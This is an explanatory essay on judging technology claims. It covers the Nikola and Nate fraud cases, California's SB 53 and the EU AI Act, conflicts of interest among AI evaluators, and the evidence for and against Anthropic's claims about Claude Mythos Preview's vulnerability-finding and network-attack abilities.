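Fraud law protects people who buy a company's shares, even if the company has no product to sell. Trevor Milton founded Nikola to make electric and hydrogen trucks. When he unveiled the first one, the Nikola One, in December 2016, he told the audience that it "fully functions and works". Prosecutors alleged in 2021 that the prototype had no gears or motors, and that the screens in the cab were tablets or other computer displays showing images made for the event (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former Nikola Corporation CEO Trevor Milton Charged In Securities Fraud Scheme*).

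In January 2018 Nikola posted a film, captioned "Behold, the Nikola One in motion," in which the truck seemed to drive along a level road. The film-makers had towed it to the top of a hill, where the driver released the brakes and let it roll. CDLLife's *Nikola founder sentenced for misleading investors with staged video* quotes a complaint by the financial regulator, the SEC, which says they did this three times to get enough footage. Someone also sped up the clip.

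The truck was indeed moving. When an investment firm betting against Nikola's shares exposed the film in September 2020, the company replied that it had never described the truck as moving under its own power. As in the Colgate case, the pictures conveyed a claim that the company had avoided putting into words.

Besides the film, prosecutors could point to Milton's claim that Nikola was producing hydrogen for under $4 a kilogram, when it was producing none and paying a supplier $16. Tens of thousands of ordinary investors bought shares between March and September 2020, and some lost retirement savings. The SEC (2021) cited the film in its own lawsuit as part of a false claim that the truck could move under its own power. An SEC director said in the agency's announcement that Milton, having chosen to promote Nikola on social media, had to communicate "completely, accurately and truthfully".

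A company does not have to tell investors everything. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not break the main federal rule against misleading statements to investors by staying silent, but can break it by telling a half-truth. A company that says nothing about how well its robot works is therefore in a safer legal position than one that says the robot "works" and leaves out the failures.

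The jury saw the film as part of the evidence and convicted Milton in October 2022 after a few hours of deliberation. Transport Topics' *Nikola Founder Trevor Milton Sentenced to Four Years* notes that the case was unusual because his false statements were public. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, according to *Trevor Milton Sentenced To Four Years In Prison For Securities Fraud Scheme* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

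President Trump pardoned Milton in March 2025 (Ott, 2025). Two weeks earlier, prosecutors had asked for nearly $700 million in compensation for shareholders, which Milton no longer has to pay, according to Axios' *Trevor Milton, convicted Nikola founder and Utah entrepreneur, pardoned by Trump* (2025). That September, the SEC permanently dropped its lawsuit against him and said this did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases (Silver, 2025, *SEC Dismisses Civil Action Against Nikola Ex-CEO Milton*).

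The pardon spared Milton the punishment and makes the law look like a weaker deterrent, but it is not evidence that the truck could drive. The conviction also came only after four years and nine months. An investor who saw the film in 2018 and reasoned that Nikola would not dare to fake it would have been wrong.

### Nate's shopping app

In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York used the same laws to charge Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had told investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases on other companies' websites without human help. Prosecutors alleged that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand and that the rate of automation was effectively zero. Nate had raised more than $40 million.

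These are allegations, but they illustrate how little an investor could have learned by trying the app. The order would arrive whether software or a contractor had placed it, so its arrival was almost no evidence of automation (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The investor needed to see Nate's internal records to tell which had placed it.

These laws do not directly protect people who do not invest, but those people can still use them. A company takes a bigger legal risk by misleading investors than by posting a vague video, so a journalist can check whether the company makes the same claim to investors, in equally definite words.

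### What California and the EU require

AI-specific laws mostly address dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more powerful models. Most such measures were voluntary, but a few governments had begun to turn them into law.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. When they release a new or substantially changed model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may black out trade secrets and security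 details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. As worded, the rule covers exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one. A developer that falsely claimed that its model could carry out catastrophic cyberattacks could therefore face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The rule would not cover a misleading video of a model doing an everyday task, such as booking a holiday.

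The EU's AI Act covers more developers, but much of the information it requires goes to officials. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office can request, and publish a summary of their training data. A model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must test it with standardised methods, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

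Neither law requires a company to disclose how many attempts a promotional video took or whether a person was steering the robot in it. General rules on misleading advertising still apply in both places. Many robot companies and small AI start-ups do not train models large enough to fall under the strictest duties. The fact that a company is subject to an AI law therefore does not mean that its promotional video has passed any official check.

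SB 53 also requires less than California's own advisers had recommended. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, proposed a policy of "trust but verify". It recommended third-party evaluations, and legal "safe harbours" so that researchers who test a model without its developer's permission need not fear being sued. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but not to use them. The EU's code of practice from July 2025 comes closer to the report's proposals. It generally calls for developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators, though it allows exceptions and signing it is voluntary.

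### Who tests, and on whose terms

When a model is described as "independently tested", the evaluator may have examined it for weeks or only read the developer's results, and the developer may have paid for the work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators can have a conflict of interest when they take money from the developers they test or sell them other services. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, covering access to the model, payment that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside.

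An evaluator's fee matters less than whether the evaluator would still have been paid, and free to publish, if the result had been bad. A private agreement can keep these terms from readers, as Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath did for a time. If a developer can veto publication, outsiders may see only the favourable evaluations.

Evaluators can keep their questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, but this does not fully solve the problem. In a simulated market of AI developers, evaluators and customers, Dave and colleagues found that secret questions brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. They treat the simulation as a source of ideas to investigate.

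Government evaluators rely on developers for models to test, though not for fees. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it can compare a new model with earlier ones. The law firm Stephenson Harwood considers this the institute's main advantage. The institute also works with the industry it tests, and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. A reader should know that the institute benefits from good relations with developers, though this is not a reason to dismiss its findings.

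### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, which made its claims about the model hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools.

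Restricting the model probably cost Anthropic sales, which made its warning more credible. But its partners would have to pay for the model once they used up their free credits, worth up to $100 million.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's technical evidence. In one test, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The researchers also disclosed that the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and that they could not have known beforehand which would succeed.

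Outsiders could not check most of the discoveries, because over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the hash. Anthropic promised to release the reports later so that anyone could check them against the hashes. A match proves that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw is serious or that Mythos found it without help.

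### What the British institute measured

The AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, that an attacker has to take over in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

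The report is unusually useful to outsiders because it gives the number of attempts and describes what the model failed to do. Mythos did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. The simulated networks also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but said it could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

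Ten attempts is also a small sample. With three successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. This uncertainty matters little for the claim that such an attack is possible, but it makes it hard to predict how often one would work.

#### Two models with one name

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18 per cent of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement.

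The existence of two versions of Mythos caused confusion, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic's partners had the stronger version, but some of the published scores came from the earlier one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones in 3 attempts out of 10, so people who compared it with the earlier Mythos reasonably saw little difference. Evaluation reports should give the exact version and the date, since the name alone may not identify what the evaluator tested.

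### What the critics disputed

Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, dismissed the project as "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

Epoch AI's review suggests that he was partly right. It separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, or working out how to use it in an attack. Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Much of Mythos's lead came from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others, so the fourth, the British institute's simulations, is especially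 valuable as a check.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But organisations were also spending far more on the search, and Epoch points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

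The security company AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This weakens Anthropic's claim somewhat, although recognising a flaw that someone else has found may be much easier than searching a whole program for it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos, of which only one was a security flaw, and a minor one. Their lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools. But curl is a poor guide to how Mythos does on ordinary software, because it is among the most heavily checked programs in the world and other AI tools had already searched it, so there may have been few flaws left to find.

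#### How serious were the flaws?

Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. Its *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) says that Mythos had found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws, by its own rating, in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 per cent were real, but fewer were serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later compared Claude's ratings with those of the software's maintainers.

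| When | Who checked the ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Contractors working for Anthropic, on 198 reports | Agreed exactly with Claude on 89% |
| May | Six security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, on 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated serious | Confirmed 62.4% as serious |
| After nearly five months | Maintainers, on published flaws with both ratings | Rated 51.3% serious, compared with Claude's 91.5% |

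The flaws were rated less serious the further the rating was from Anthropic's control. The three results cover different sets of flaws, so they do not show that Claude's judgement got worse. Maintainers may also play down problems in their own software, although they know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. A journalist who repeated "thousands of serious vulnerabilities" in April should have added that a model had made most of the ratings.

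Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, found other problems. Anthropic had published entries for only about 10 per cent of its 26,153 findings. Its summary page gave a total of 421 repaired flaws, but its detailed list showed 202. The list also contained more withdrawn findings (245) than repaired ones. These early figures probably overstate how often Mythos is wrong, because someone can withdraw a mistaken report faster than a volunteer can repair a real flaw. Garrity still considers such AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

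The slow repairs are weak evidence against Mythos for the same reason. By 22 May developers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, which Schneier found suspicious. Anthropic said that the maintainers were overwhelmed and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. This explanation is plausible and fits Garrity's view that people still have to check and repair what the model finds.

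In October 2026, Anthropic began letting qualified security professionals apply to use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. More specialists can now test a Mythos model on software they choose and publish what it misses.
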